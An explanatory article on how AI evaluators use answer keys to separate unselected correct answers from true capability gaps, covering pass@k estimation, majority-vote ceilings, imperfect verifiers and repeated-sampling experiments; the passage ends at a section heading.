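# Using an answer key to tell unselected correct answers from real capability gaps in AI evaluation

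## Why one wrong answer can mean several different things

An answer key is a record of correct answers, or an exact test of correctness, that the evaluator hides from the model. In most evaluations, the evaluator asks a language model each question once, compares the reply with the key, and reports the percentage of replies that match. All wrong replies lower that percentage equally, but they can have different causes. The model may never produce a correct answer to the question, or it may produce one, say, one time in four, and the evaluator saw a wrong attempt. Many systems also make several attempts and submit only one, so a system can find the right answer but submit a wrong one.

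*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system that writes mathematical proofs can fail. In one run, the system produces no correct proof. In another, it has a correct proof in memory but submits a flawed revision instead. Both runs get the same score, so a developer who sees only the score does not know whether to improve the system's mathematics or its judgement of finished proofs. An evaluator with the answer key can find out by grading the proofs that the system did not submit.

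### Sampling, temperature and greedy decoding

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). To write an answer, the system picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

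$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q)\times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1)\times P(a_3 \mid q, a_1, a_2)\times\cdots$$

For any question, the model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it might write. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) stresses that the model's output is the whole distribution, and that choosing a word from it is a separate decision. A text with high probability is typical of the language the model learned from, but not necessarily true.

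Sampling chooses each token at random. Aboulalaâ compares it to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one per token, with each piece as long as its token's probability. The most likely token has the longest piece, but the dart often lands elsewhere, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step instead of sampling. In principle, it gives the same answer on every run, but that answer need not be the most probable one overall. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has probability 0.30. After B, one continuation has probability 0.9, so that complete answer has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with A, so it can never reach the more probable answer that starts with B.

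Temperature, written $T$, reshapes the probability distribution before a token is drawn. It raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.67 and 0.33 at $T = 2$. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that temperature changes how aggressively decoding explores the model's knowledge, but not the knowledge itself.

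The best temperature setting depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, tested this on a 679-million-parameter version. A temperature of 0.2 was best when the model had one attempt at a problem, while 0.8 was best when it had 100 attempts and needed only one success, because higher temperatures produce more varied programs. A wrong answer is therefore always evidence about a model at a particular decoding setting.

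### Eight answers to one question

Suppose an evaluator asks a model how many positive divisors 360 has. The correct answer is 24. The evaluator samples eight answers, called the candidate pool, in this order: 12, 24, 12, 6, 12, 24, 20, 12. Two are correct. Four share the same mistake: the working drops the factor 5, which leaves the 12 divisors of 72. The other two are each wrong in a different way.

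An evaluation that scores only the first sample, 12, records a failure. If the second sample had come first, it would have recorded a success, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model does on this question. A more stable measure is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. Two of the eight answers are correct, so the estimate is 25%.

A vote returns the most common answer, which here is 12 again. Voting is a good method on the whole. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced it for sampled chains of reasoning, found that it beat greedy decoding in arithmetic on all four models tested. It works when the wrong answers differ from one another. If the four runs that gave 12 had given four different wrong numbers, the two 24s would have won with a quarter of the votes. Drawing more answers makes things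 worse when many runs give the same wrong answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a vote settles on the model's most common answer as the pool grows, so a larger pool would make 12 more certain to win. In a real case logged in *Correct but Unselectable* (2026), the seventh candidate ended in the correct option, J, but the majority went to A.

A selector is any rule that picks an answer from the pool without using the key. Voting is one kind, and a scoring model is another. The scoring model, which can be a second model or the same one with different instructions, reads each worked solution and gives it a score. If the second or sixth solution scores highest, the system returns 24 and the evaluator records a success. Otherwise the evaluator records a failure, even though the pool is the same.

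With the key, the evaluator can grade all eight and find the two correct ones. The measure that goes with this is coverage, or pass@k: the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Picking a correct answer from the pool by means of the key is oracle selection. No deployed system can do it, since a system that had the key would not need the model. It is useful as a limit, because no selector can pick a correct answer that is not in the pool. (A system that merges several attempts into a new answer is not bound by this limit.)

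The oracle gap is the difference between coverage and the accuracy of a stated reference, so its size depends on the reference chosen. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ran a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, eight times on each of the 500 software repair tasks in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. A single attempt solved 67.0% of tasks, their selector reached 76.4%, and at least one of the eight attempts worked for 79.0%. The oracle gap is therefore 12.0 points against the single attempt and 2.6 points against the selector. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) call the gap that remains after selection the "generation-verification gap", while Bay and Yearick call it an "identifiability gap".

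Pass@k comes from code generation, where tests can check a program automatically. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) reported how often their system found an acceptable program within a fixed number of trials. Chen and colleagues credited them with the measure and gave it an unbiased estimator. They described it as the best of $k$ samples picked by "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

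### Generation failure, selection failure and capability gap

A selection failure occurs when the pool contains a correct answer but the system returns a wrong one. The divisor question is an example, whether the system returns the first sample or the winner of the vote. If it returns the first sample, no selector ran, so adding one may fix the failure. A generation failure occurs when the pool contains no correct answer at a stated number of samples.

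The mix of these two failures varies widely between settings. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) tested a selector that compares candidates in pairs, as in a knockout competition. With GPT-5.2's answers to problems from HMMT, a mathematics contest, 57% of problems had no correct candidate and only 1.1% were selection failures, so a perfect selector would have barely improved accuracy. *GRACE* (2026), a system that answers questions about data tables, had a larger share of selection failures. Of its 263 candidate pools, 59 held no correct answer, and in another 28 a correct answer was present but the system chose a wrong one or rejected the whole pool. Selection therefore accounted for about a third of its failures, which can't be inferred from its overall accuracy of 66.9%.

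Selection failures also have more than one cause. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) examined selectors that choose between programs by running model-written tests. Sometimes the tests contained enough information to identify a correct program but the selection rule did not use it, so a better rule would help. In other cases, correct and incorrect programs behaved identically on every test, so no rule that relied on those tests could tell them apart, and only better tests would help.

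A capability gap is a stronger claim than a generation failure, because it means that the model cannot produce the answer under any reasonable prompting, sampling or training effort. A pool with no correct candidate is stronger evidence of a capability gap when the pool is larger. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of reaching 24 on each independent attempt. Eight attempts will all miss about two times in three, since $0.95^8 \approx 0.66$, while a hundred attempts will all miss less than one time in a hundred. Sunkaraneni and colleagues therefore divide the tasks with no correct candidate into blind spots, where the chance of success is exactly zero, and ordinary bad luck. Going from eight attempts to sixteen raised their coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%, which suggests that bad luck explains little of what was left, though they note that a plateau does not measure the blind spots. A true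 blind spot under one prompt might also disappear under another prompt, with tools, or after further training. Grading alone therefore cannot establish a capability gap, because someone must also judge how many of these changes it is reasonable to try.

### Three senses of "ranked"

Researchers often write that a model "ranked" a correct answer below a wrong one. They can mean that the model produced the correct answer less often, that it gave the correct answer a lower probability, or that it preferred the wrong answer when asked to judge the candidates. These three measures can produce different rankings of the same candidates.

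In the divisor example, 12 is the most frequent answer, but the single most probable solution could end in 24 even if 12 comes up twice as often. This is because the model's probability applies to a complete text. Many different worked solutions end in 12 and many others end in 24, each with a tiny probability, and an answer's frequency in the pool reflects the sum over all the solutions that reach it. The most probable solution isn't necessarily correct, either. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) found that more probable answers are often more accurate when comparing answers to different questions in a dataset, but that probability was a poor guide among repeated answers to the same question. Probability can still help with selection. In the Codex study, a version of the model with extra training solved 37.7% of problems with one sample and 44.5% when the selector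 took the sample with the highest average log-probability per token from a hundred. Oracle selection from the same hundred samples reached 77.5%.

To get the model's judgement, an evaluator can show it a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is correct, or show it two answers and ask which is better. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the first method, scoring each answer by the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". The way the evaluator asks can matter as much as the choice of model. In Dahal and colleagues' system, workers write proofs and rate their confidence in them, and a controller running on the same model gives a verdict on each proof it reviews. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on olympiad proofs, the workers' ratings put a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected by chance,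 while the controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time.

### Three uses of the key

Grading every candidate shows whether the model produced the right answer within a given number of attempts. Because this doesn't change what the model sees, the result describes its ordinary behaviour. It gives no information about answers the model might have produced but didn't. When there are few possible answers, the model can also succeed by luck. Eight random guesses at a yes-or-no question will include the right answer more than 99% of the time.

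If the pool holds no correct answer, the evaluator can add one to test whether the selector, or the model acting as judge, would have ranked it first. For example, if all eight attempts at the divisor question had been wrong, the evaluator would add 24 to the pool and check whether it scored above 12. Gekhman and colleagues did this with factual questions, adding the known answer whenever a thousand samples had failed to include it. A high score for the added answer means that some of the relevant knowledge is present and that the obstacle is producing the answer. This still counts as a generation failure, because the evaluator supplied the correct answer.

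The evaluator can also test whether the model recognises the correct answer, usually with a multiple-choice question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) mixed the correct answer with three plausible wrong ones and shuffled the order, so that the correct answer appeared in each position twice over eight trials. Many of their questions came in two directions. For example, one might ask where the band Oasis played its first concert, and the reverse question would ask which band first played at that club. Nearly all of the 13 models did worse on the reverse questions when they had to produce the answer, but none did clearly worse when they only had to recognise it.

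Recognition is the easiest of these tests to pass, partly because blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. The difficulty also depends on the wrong options. When the evaluator adds the correct answer, 24, to a pool of sampled answers, the model has to choose it over mistakes that it actually makes. In a multiple-choice question, the examiner chooses the wrong options. A model that picks 24 from a list with 7, 100 and 361 has shown much less than one that prefers 24 to 12.

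## The mathematics of producing a correct answer and of choosing it

Grading a pool of eight answers shows how many of those eight were correct. Usually the evaluator wants to know something more general: how often the model would find the answer with four attempts, say, or with a thousand, and how often a system built on the model would return it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes the chance that such a system succeeds as a product of two probabilities:

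$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{a correct candidate exists}) \times P(\text{it is selected} \mid \text{it exists})$$

More attempts can only raise coverage, the chance that at least one answer is correct. But they can lower the chance of choosing a correct answer, because each new attempt may add a wrong one that the selector picks instead.

### Estimating pass@k from one pool

Suppose the evaluator wants pass@4 for the divisor question, where two of the eight sampled answers were correct. The direct method, which Kulal and colleagues used, is to draw four answers and record whether any is correct. This gives the correct value on average, but the results are noisy because each question yields only a yes or a no.

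The evaluator can do better by considering every set of four answers in the pool of eight. There are 70 such sets. Six of the eight answers are wrong, and 15 of the 70 sets contain only wrong ones. The other 55 contain at least one correct answer, so the estimate of pass@4 is 55/70, or 0.786. For a pool of $n$ answers with $c$ correct ones, the general formula is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

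The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the pool without replacement are all wrong. Here that is $\frac{6}{8}\times\frac{5}{7}\times\frac{4}{6}\times\frac{3}{5} = 0.214$. With hundreds of samples, the binomial coefficients become too large for ordinary computer arithmetic, so Chen and colleagues published a short program that computes the ratio by multiplying it term by term.

The formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is the true pass@k. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is $p$, any $k$ of them all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the true pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. The formula averages over all sets of $k$ attempts, so its average over repetitions is also $1-(1-p)^k$.

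Skipping the counting and putting the observed rate of 25% straight into that expression gives $1 - 0.75^4 = 0.684$, but this shortcut underestimates pass@4 on average. If the true rate were exactly 25%, the true pass@4 would be 0.684, and the formula's estimate of 0.786 would be too high for this pool. But a model with that rate would not produce two correct answers in every pool of eight. Some pools would have none, for which the formula gives 0, and others would have one (0.5) or three (0.929). Weighted by how often each kind of pool occurs, the formula's estimates average the true value of 0.684, while the shortcut's average only 0.61. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still underestimates pass@k even when the pool is more than five times as large as $k$. They drew 200 samples per problem and reported pass@k for $k$ up to 100.

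An estimate from one small pool is still rough, as the jump from 0.5 to 0.929 shows. Evaluators get usable precision by averaging over many questions.

### Why the average success rate misleads

Pass@k for a benchmark should be calculated for each question and then averaged, not calculated from the average success rate. For example, suppose a model never solves the first of two questions and solves the second half the time. With four attempts, it has no chance of solving the first and a 94% chance of solving the second, so the benchmark's pass@4 is 0.47. Using the mean success rate of 25% would instead give a prediction of 0.68. The error grows with more attempts, as the true pass@k approaches 0.5 and the prediction approaches 1.

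Uneven difficulty lowers coverage on real benchmarks too. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, which had an average success rate of 27% on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have reached 96% coverage. The coverage calculated from the per-problem success rates is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

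Bay and Yearick write coverage in a way that takes this into account. Let $\theta$ be the model's success rate on a question picked at random from the benchmark. Then

$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\theta)^n\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over questions. As $n$ grows, coverage approaches $1-\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of questions on which the success rate is exactly zero. In the two-question example, that limit is one half.

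Coverage usually approaches its limit slowly. After $n$ attempts, the model has almost certainly solved the questions whose success rate is well above $1/n$ and has probably missed those well below it. Going from 1,000 attempts to 2,000 therefore mostly adds questions that the model solves about once in one or two thousand tries, so the gain depends on how many such questions the benchmark contains. Bay and Yearick work this out for success rates that follow a beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The share of unsolved questions then falls as a power law, in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$. A small $\alpha$ means that many questions have success rates close to zero.

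With $\alpha = 0.5$, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples. If 20% of questions remain unsolved after 100 attempts each, reaching 10% takes about 400 attempts and reaching 5% takes about 1,600. If the model instead had the same 50% success rate on every question, one more attempt would halve the unsolved share. The slow decline in the first case is why researchers can keep reporting gains after thousands of samples, and why each further gain takes so many more.

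### The effective number of samples

The spread of difficulty also limits how much repeated sampling can improve an estimate of benchmark accuracy. Suppose an evaluator has $M$ questions drawn from some wider population, such as all competition problems of a certain kind, and samples $n$ answers to each. The evaluator wants the model's mean accuracy $s$ on the whole population. The variance of the estimate is

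$$\frac{s(1-s)}{M}\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right], \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{s(1-s)}$$

More attempts per question shrink the second term in the bracket but not the first. The first term comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark, so only more questions can reduce it. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the results of two attempts at the same question are. It is zero if all questions are equally hard for the model, and one if the model always solves some questions and never solves the rest.

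Bay and Yearick express the same fact as an effective number of samples:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

This is how many independent attempts, each at a different question, would give the same precision as $n$ attempts at one question. The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing five people in one household gives less precision than interviewing one person in each of five households. For the two-question benchmark, $\rho$ is one third, so four attempts per question are equivalent to two independent ones, and no number of attempts is equivalent to more than $1/\rho$, or three.

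Bay and Yearick measured values of $\rho$ between 0.41 and 0.61 on public logs of Llama 3 models, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. At these values, 10,000 attempts at a problem are only about as informative as two independent attempts for estimating mean accuracy. An evaluator who treated 256 attempts per question as independent would, at $\rho = 0.5$, report a confidence interval about eleven times too narrow. For the same budget, sampling more questions improves the estimate more than sampling more attempts per question.

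Finding out whether a model can solve a particular question can take far more than two or three samples. If the model's success rate on the question is one in a thousand, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, a thousand attempts will include a success 63% of the time, and ten thousand will almost always include one, whatever the value of $\rho$ for the benchmark. Repeated attempts at one question are close to independent in practice. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions on the same problems, the correlation within a problem was about 0.0007. They state that the formula applies to estimates of mean accuracy and treat coverage separately.

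The limit also goes away if the evaluator only cares about performance on the benchmark's own questions. The choice of questions then adds no random error to the estimate, so more samples keep improving it.

### Predicting coverage from a small sample

The pass@k formula works only when the pool holds at least $k$ answers. Measuring pass@10,000 directly on a few hundred questions would take millions of samples, so researchers extrapolate from smaller pools. They usually compute pass@k for small $k$, plot it against $k$ on log-log axes, and extend the line.

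*Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) raises several objections to predicting success rates at large $k$ by fitting a line to estimates at smaller $k$. Ordinary regression assumes independent data points with equal noise. But for any one question, the estimates at every $k$ come from the same two numbers, the pool size and the count of correct answers, so they aren't independent, and their noise varies with $k$. The power law may also hold only at large $k$, in which case a line through the early points has the wrong slope. Some of the paper's fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%.

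They instead model the difficulty of the questions with a beta distribution over $\theta$, the chance that the model solves a question in one attempt. They choose the distribution that makes the observed counts of successes most likely, then average $1-(1-\theta)^k$ over it to predict coverage at any $k$. They also give each new attempt to the question with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favor of the one with the fewest attempts. Coverage at large $k$ depends almost entirely on the hardest questions, so there is little point in finding out whether the model solves an easy one 25% or 75% of the time.

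They tested this on mathematics, competitive programming and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests on which a "success" means that the model complied. A harmful response that occurs once in ten thousand attempts will still occur often in a product with millions of users. They compared the predictions with results from 10,000 real samples per question. Given 10,000 samples for the whole benchmark, or roughly fifty to a hundred per question, their method's predictions were closest to those results. For some models, its squared error was less than a tenth of the older methods' error.

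Iyengar's results are less favourable to this kind of model. When Iyengar used 32 samples per problem in mathematics and programming to predict coverage up to 8,192 attempts, a simple power law was off by 2.6 percentage points on average and a beta model by 3.3. Part of the difference may come from the sampling, since Iyengar gave every problem the same number of attempts. Kazdan and colleagues found it hard to separate the benefit of their sampling rule from that of their model on real data. It seems too early to say which method is best.

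Neither method can show that an unsolved question is solvable. Kazdan and colleagues built an artificial benchmark in which half the questions had a success rate of 30% and half were impossible. When they spread the samples evenly, their predictions were too high, because a small number of failures looks the same whether a question is impossible or merely hard. A beta distribution also gives no probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so a fitted curve always approaches 100% coverage as the number of samples grows, even if some questions are impossible.

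### What zero successes can rule out

When every answer in the pool is wrong, the natural estimate of the success rate is zero, but many small success rates would produce the same result. To find the largest plausible one, the evaluator can ask which rate would make $n$ failures in a row happen only 5% of the time. Solving $(1-\theta)^n = 0.05$ gives

$$\theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

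because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 100 failures, the evaluator can rule out success rates above about 3% at the 95% confidence level. After 10,000 failures the bound is about 0.03%. The approximation is poor for small pools: after eight failures the exact bound is 31%, while $3/n$ gives 37.5%.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true success rate were exactly at the bound, the next $n$ attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time. So at this confidence level, a hundred failures are consistent with a model that would very probably succeed at least once in the next hundred attempts.

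Chen and colleagues tested their Codex model on a programming problem that involved encoding and decoding a string by cycling groups of three characters, and the model solved it in 0.5% of samples. An evaluator who drew a hundred samples would see only failures 61% of the time, and might well report that the model couldn't solve the problem. With a thousand samples, the evaluator would find a solution more than 99% of the time.

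The bound also applies to one question at a time. If a benchmark had 200 questions and the model's success rate on each equaled the bound, about ten would show no successes by chance. An evaluator who declares every question with no successes beyond the model's ability will therefore be wrong about some of them.

### Why voting reaches a ceiling

When a system chooses its answer by vote, the result depends on how often each wrong answer occurs, as the divisor question showed. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The remaining 30% of its answers are other mistakes that hardly ever repeat. Breaking ties at random, the chances work out as follows:

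| Attempts | A correct answer is in the pool | The vote returns it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | about 11% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.01% |

The vote's accuracy rises slightly at first, because a few extra attempts are enough to outvote mistakes that occur only once. It then falls, because the expected lead of the common wrong answer grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The correct answer therefore becomes less likely to win by luck. If the correct answer were the most common one, accuracy would approach 100% for the same reason.

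Across a benchmark, the accuracy of voting therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this the modal ceiling (the mode is the most common value). They measured it using logs of a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 256 samples for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Coverage reached 88%, while voting levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong, but with varied wrong answers.

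The gap was smaller on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems. With 10,000 samples per problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage and 87% accuracy by voting, and the 70-billion-parameter version reached 100% and 97%. Bay and Yearick's program could not parse the answers on MATH, but Iyengar reports 98% coverage and about 43% voting accuracy there for the 8B model. The vote returned a correct answer for fewer than half of the problems where the pool contained one. Some of the coverage may come from guessing, since a short numerical answer can turn up by chance in thousands of attempts. The models date from 2024, and the size of the gap depends on the model and the benchmark.

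Bay and Yearick suggest that a vote needs roughly as many samples as there are "effective answers", defined as one divided by the sum of the squared answer frequencies. The median on MATH-500 was about thirteen. The rule is reasonable for a whole benchmark but can fail badly on a single question. The example above has only four effective answers, yet a vote over a hundred attempts still comes out right about one time in nine. How fast a vote settles depends mainly on how close the two leading answers are.

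### What a faulty grader does to coverage

All of this assumes that the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it passes 1% of wrong answers. For a single attempt, that hardly matters. But if a model gives 100 wrong answers to a question, the chance that at least one of them passes is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63$$

The evaluator would then have a 63% chance of recording a success on a question the model never solved. With 500 wrong answers, the chance is over 99%. Coverage is unusually sensitive to this kind of error because a single false pass is enough to count a question as solved. It is most sensitive on the hardest questions, which have the most wrong answers. If the model's true success rate on a question is one in a thousand, only about one in eleven passing answers will be correct.

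Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. A grader that rejects 20% of correct answers lowers the model's measured success rate per attempt by 20%, and more attempts make up for this. But if the grader rejects every correct answer to a question, for example because the key is wrong, the evaluator will record a generation failure however many attempts the model makes.

The 63% figure assumes that false passes are spread evenly over all questions, but often they aren't. A fixed set of software tests might accept no wrong programs for 99 questions and every wrong program for the hundredth, which is also an average false-pass rate of 1%. The error then adds at most one percentage point to coverage, however many samples the evaluator draws. So the average rate gives only a worst case. To find out how much false passes actually raise coverage, the evaluator has to look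 at the answers that passed, starting with questions that have one or two passes among hundreds of failures.

### Selecting with an imperfect verifier

A deployed system without the key may use a verifier, such as a set of tests, which is a selector that accepts or rejects each answer separately. The system can then keep sampling until an answer is accepted. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argued that a weak model often could not match a strong one this way. When the system stops at the first accepted answer, its accuracy depends on how often accepted answers are correct. Extra sampling raises the chance of finding an answer the verifier accepts, but it doesn't make accepted answers more likely to be correct.

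The experiments used short Python problems from two benchmarks. The benchmarks' original tests served as the verifier, and much longer sets of tests determined whether a program was really correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. For several models, that share was so large that even unlimited resampling would have left them less accurate than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time.

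They also found that the best number of attempts was small if a false pass does harm, such as leaving a hidden bug in a product. A simplified model with figures from Llama 3.1 8B shows why. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The first attempt produces an accepted correct program 56% of the time and an accepted wrong one 11% of the time. If the tests reject the first attempt, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and a second rejection raises it to 97%. A third attempt is therefore more likely to produce an accepted wrong program (21%) than an accepted correct one (15%). If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, the system should give up after two attempts, even when sampling is free.

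The models in that study are now old, and its tasks were short exercises with tests written by people, so its numbers say little about current systems. The argument for a ceiling doesn't depend on them, and later work has made it more exact. Iyengar derives a formula for a single question. Let $p$ be the model's success rate, $\tau$ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. An attempt is correct and accepted with probability $a = \tau p$, and accepted at all with probability $s = \tau p + f(1-p)$. If the system draws $N$ answers and returns a random accepted one, its chance of success is

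$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and $a/s$ is the chance that an accepted answer is correct. For a verifier that accepts all correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling $a/s$ is 81% on a question with a 30% success rate but only 34% on a question with a 5% success rate. Ten attempts at the harder question give 40% coverage and 27% accuracy, and a hundred give 99% coverage and 34% accuracy.

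Iyengar also proves that false passes lower accuracy by at most $Nf$, so a verifier with a false-pass rate of 1% loses at most five percentage points over five attempts. A verifier can look nearly perfect in a trial with few samples even when its ceiling is quite low.

The two papers use "false positive rate" for different things. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which was lower for stronger models. Iyengar means the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which was higher for stronger models. Both findings can be true because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to catch but much less frequent. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 30% of its mistakes, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 2% of its mistakes. About 3% of the strong model's accepted answers are wrong, compared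 with 15% of the weak model's.

Asking the verifier again may not help either. If a wrong answer fools most judges, a majority vote will accept it more often than a single judge would. Iyengar shows that, with many samples, extra verification lowers the ceiling whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

Many verifiers give each answer a score, so the system can set a stricter threshold for acceptance and sample for longer. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case. As the threshold rises, the verifier accepts fewer correct and wrong answers, and accuracy approaches a limit that depends on how many times higher the acceptance rate is for correct answers than for wrong ones at the highest scores. On the question with a 5% success rate, a ratio of 10 gives the same 34% ceiling as before, but a ratio of 100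 gives 84%. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, accuracy can reach 100%. Returning the highest-scoring of $N$ answers leads to the same limit as $N$ grows. The ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues described therefore applies to a fixed pass-or-fail test, and a system with a scoring verifier may exceed it.

Small trials can't show how a verifier's accuracy will change with more samples. Accuracy with few samples depends on how well the verifier rejects the worst answers, while accuracy with many depends on how well it orders the best ones, which is a separate ability. Dorner and colleagues prove that two verifiers can have identical accuracy at every number of samples up to some point, after which one falls towards zero and the other rises towards 100%. Accuracy can't fall if higher-scored answers are always more likely to be correct, but even then, a verifier whose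 accuracy is still rising may either stop improving at once or go on to become perfect. On a real GSM8K question, Dorner and colleagues observed verifiers that performed alike with few samples but very differently with many.

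## Experiments that grade many answers to the same question

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave freely downloadable models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem and graded every attempt. The problems came from five benchmarks, covering school arithmetic, competition mathematics, formal proofs, competitive programming and software repair.

Coverage rose on all five, and small models had some of the steepest gains. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of problems from the MATH benchmark with one attempt each and 57% with 10,000. Gemma-2B, with about two billion parameters, went from 0.02% to 7.1% in competitive programming. But none of the eight Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, solved any programming problem in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little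 code. Another possible reason is that a number can match an answer key by luck much more easily than a program can pass a set of tests.

Without the key, a system could use very little of the added coverage on MATH. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by more than 15 points, but none of the selectors that Brown and colleagues tried gained more than one point. In their software repair experiment, the benchmark's own tests picked out the successful attempts. With this oracle selection, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 56% of tasks with 250 attempts, up from 15.9% with one. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt, but it had to submit its answer without seeing the test results.

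Brown and colleagues also checked whether correct answers came from correct reasoning. They read 105 worked solutions to school arithmetic problems in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the keyed answer, and judged the reasoning sound in 96. Even on problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time, 11 of 15 solutions were sound and only one was clearly wrong. The other three were for a problem whose keyed answer was wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model sometimes gave that answer and got credit for it. The stronger 70-billion-parameter model never gave it in 10,000 attempts, so the problem was counted as a generation failure for the stronger model.

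The programming benchmarks had similar faults. In 11.3% of the software repair tasks, the tests could pass a program on one run and fail the same program on the next. Brown and colleagues ran known correct solutions to 122 competitive programming problems through the benchmark's tests, which rejected at least one correct solution for 35 of the problems. Some problems allow several correct outputs, but the tests accepted only one, so a correct program passed only if it happened to produce that output.

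### What a few more attempts add for current agents

Current models still gain a good deal from extra attempts, even with far fewer attempts. In the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark, an agent has up to eight hours to complete each task by typing commands into a computer. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) compared pass@1 with pass@5 on the benchmark's leaderboard. Going from one attempt to five added 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

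These gains put a lower limit on the share of tasks that each model solves only some of the time. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, four extra attempts raise its chance of at least one success by $1-(1-p)^5-p$. This gain is zero for tasks that the model always or never solves, and it peaks at about 53 points when $p$ is close to one third. An average gain of 20.9 points therefore implies that Fable 5.1 solves at least 39% of the tasks on some attempts but not others, give or take sampling error. For Astra the minimum is 24%. On these tasks, a single failed attempt is weak evidence about whether the model can do the work.

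Not all of this variation comes from the models' skill. Terminal-Bench's maintainers fixed 19 tasks for version 4, partly because some tests gave inconsistent results. They also found that most of the remaining errors were refusals and replies that exceeded the output limit. When a second attempt succeeds, the first may have failed only because of one of these errors. Such an error is still a failure of the deployed agent, but it isn't evidence that the task was too hard.

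### Solved at least once, or solved in one run

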